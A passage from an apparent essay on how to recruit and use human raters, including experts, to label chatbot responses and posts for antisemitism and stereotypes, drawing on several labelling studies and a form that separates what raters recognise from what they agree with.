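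*CuBEs*, by Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), compared newer models with people. Five lay raters in each of 12 countries judged 31 short scenarios about AI behaviour, such as whether a response relied on a stereotype. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one of the 11 underlying questions. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were strictest about stereotypes. With only five raters per country, some of these differences must be due to chance.

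Gemini 3 Flash matched a country's majority answer 68% of the time. The models that Ayad and colleagues tested matched people's answers most often in countries where people agreed with one another, such as Nigeria. When raters are divided, a model has no shared national opinion to match, so a low score may partly reflect that division. The raters also chose between three answers with reasons written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude missed a harm, none of the answers would have mentioned it.

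A model can also apply written principles instead of imitating a culture. Anthropic introduced a well-known version of this approach, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model compares responses using a list of principles, and its choices become training data. The historical and cultural knowledge then has to come from whoever writes the principles and from the model that applies them. A principle against antisemitic stereotypes won't help with the remark about the banks unless the model recognizes the stereotype.

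Models can often identify antisemitic posts reasonably well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight open models a written definition of antisemitism as a moderation policy. The models performed better and refused less often when prompts guided their reasoning with points specific to the subject. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) compared models' labels with an expert's, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 of 0.83. The newest models also seemed able to identify neutral reporting and criticism without help, which GPT-4 had trouble doing in the earlier work on dog whistles.

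Models therefore seem more useful for finding references that raters may have missed than for estimating what people in Pakistan think. A developer could show raters a model's explanation of a reference and let them decide whether it's right and how much it matters. These studies compared labels and didn't train a chatbot on the results, so they can't show how this approach would affect a chatbot's behaviour.

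### Who counts as an expert

The case for using expert raters depends on being able to identify experts, and researchers' standards vary a lot. Jikeli and colleagues required at least one academic course on antisemitism or some research experience. The expert in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* was a master's student in antisemitism research who had nearly finished his degree. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), the three expert raters were the paper's authors. All of these raters may have been very good at the task, but taking a course or writing the paper doesn't prove it.

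Other projects choose raters by their background. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required raters to be native speakers who had lived in the country for ten years and whose parents were both natives living there. That would exclude a historian whose mother had immigrated. *Jury Duty* (2026) required raters to identify with the culture, speak its language and spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. They were all between 24 and 30, so that they would share the same generation's references. A South African pool chosen this way would include nobody old enough to remember the necklace killings of the 1980s.

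Tests of knowledge are fairer in principle, but they have to be hard enough to tell raters apart. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) asked raters where people such as the basketball player LeBron James come from, and nearly everyone got full marks. That was enough for raters who only had to judge which units of measurement a conversation called for, but such an easy test wouldn't identify those who know an old accusation about bankers. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* came closer to a suitable test by hiding five items with known answers among the real ones and requiring raters to get four right. A developer could hide coded insults and harmless lookalikes in the same way.

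### Experts' politics, pay and distress

Critics might suspect, with some basis, that experts on hate speech share a political outlook, and that hiring them brings in their values along with their knowledge. Waseem's experts were activists, and they applied tests from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016). Those tests were based on critical race theory, a body of scholarship about how law and institutions sustain racism. Two of the six raters in the Argentine study were activists for groups that the study covered.

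Hettiachchi and colleagues found that raters' political leanings, sexist attitudes and personalities all predicted how often they agreed with experts. They asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to label tweets aimed at women in public life, and compared the results with labels that two of the researchers and a specialist in discrimination law had agreed on. Some workers' attitudes may have kept them from recognizing misogyny, or the experts' own outlook may have affected what they counted as misogyny. Hettiachchi and colleagues say the expert labels shouldn't count as the truth.

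But experts who share an outlook can still be selective about what they flag. Waseem's activists flagged far fewer tweets than the crowd did. Experts also don't always agree, as the low score for "endorse" in the emotional support study shows. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats experts' disagreements on subjective questions as something to study rather than an error to correct. A developer worried about politics could hire experts with different views and check whether they identify the same references.

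A developer could probably afford expert raters if they labeled only a fraction of the items. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, by Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), reports spending about $5,000 to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or 17 cents per judgment and 52 cents per tweet. Raters for *Jury Duty* earned $20 an hour. At that rate, two raters who each spent a minute on a tweet would cost 67 cents. Professional historians would presumably charge more, and recruitment, training and weekly meetings would add to the cost.

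The burden on raters is harder to compensate with money. Rahman and colleagues warn that long exposure to hateful material may damage raters' health. The people best placed to recognize an insult are often the people it targets, and four of the six Argentine raters belonged to groups that hate speech targets. They could skip any article for personal reasons, but nobody did. Perhaps they coped well or didn't want to seem unreliable in a paid job. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that employers on crowdsourcing sites can refuse to pay for work they don't like.

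Relying on a few knowledgeable raters also exposes them to more abuse. If 20 people in a pool of 100 know the relevant history and a developer gives all the work to them, each reads five times as much abuse as before. Explaining references to the other 80 would let the whole pool share the work, even if those raters never became quite as good.

### Separating recognition from agreement

Jikeli and colleagues designed a labelling form that partly separates what raters recognize from what they think. They used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, which more than 30 governments and international organizations have endorsed. Some people dispute parts of it, especially on criticism of Israel. Eight raters, working in pairs, applied it to tweets about Jews and Israel like this:

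1. The rater reads the tweet, which appears next to the form. If she is unsure what it means, she clicks on it to open it on Twitter, where she can look at the thread, replies and links.
2. She chooses between "confident antisemitic", "probably antisemitic", "probably not antisemitic", "confident not antisemitic" and "don't know".
3. If she chooses either of the first two, she must say which of 12 sections of the definition applies.
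4. If she personally disagrees with what the definition implies for this tweet, she ticks a box.
5. She separately records whether the tweet is negative or positive about Jews, Judaism or Israel, and whether it is calling out antisemitism.

The box works in both directions, which gives four possible results:

| | Box empty | Box ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic under the definition | She sees the problem and accepts the label | She sees that the definition covers the tweet, but wouldn't call it antisemitic herself |
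| Not antisemitic under the definition | She sees nothing antisemitic | She thinks the tweet is antisemitic, but no section covers it |

The definition covers the myth that Jews control the economy. If a chatbot made the remark about the banks, a rater who recognized the accusation but thought the label unfair would land in the top right, and one who had never heard of the accusation would land in the bottom left. A simple "unsafe" button would record both as finding nothing wrong. With this form, the developer would know to explain the accusation only to the second rater.

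If several raters think a remark is antisemitic but can't find a section of the definition that covers it, the definition may be missing something, such as a new coded insult. Most rulebooks give raters no way to report such gaps.

The bottom left also includes people who know the accusation but think the chatbot was talking about inherited wealth. Asking every rater what the remark might refer to would help identify them. The form also misses any reference that neither rater knows.

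Jikeli and colleagues let raters tick a box if they disagreed with the label the definition required, mainly so that raters would apply the definition strictly. They don't report how often anyone ticked it, and they left out tweets on which the two raters still disagreed after talking. Their published labels, which mark 1,250 of 6,941 tweets as antisemitic, therefore don't show how often raters thought a tweet met the definition but disagreed that it was antisemitic.

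A developer could use the same form for chatbot responses and keep every answer. In Coyne's terms, the raters would extend somebody else's standard when they applied the definition, and give evidence about their own views when they ticked the box. The developer could train the reward model on the first answer and show the second to whoever is responsible for the standard.
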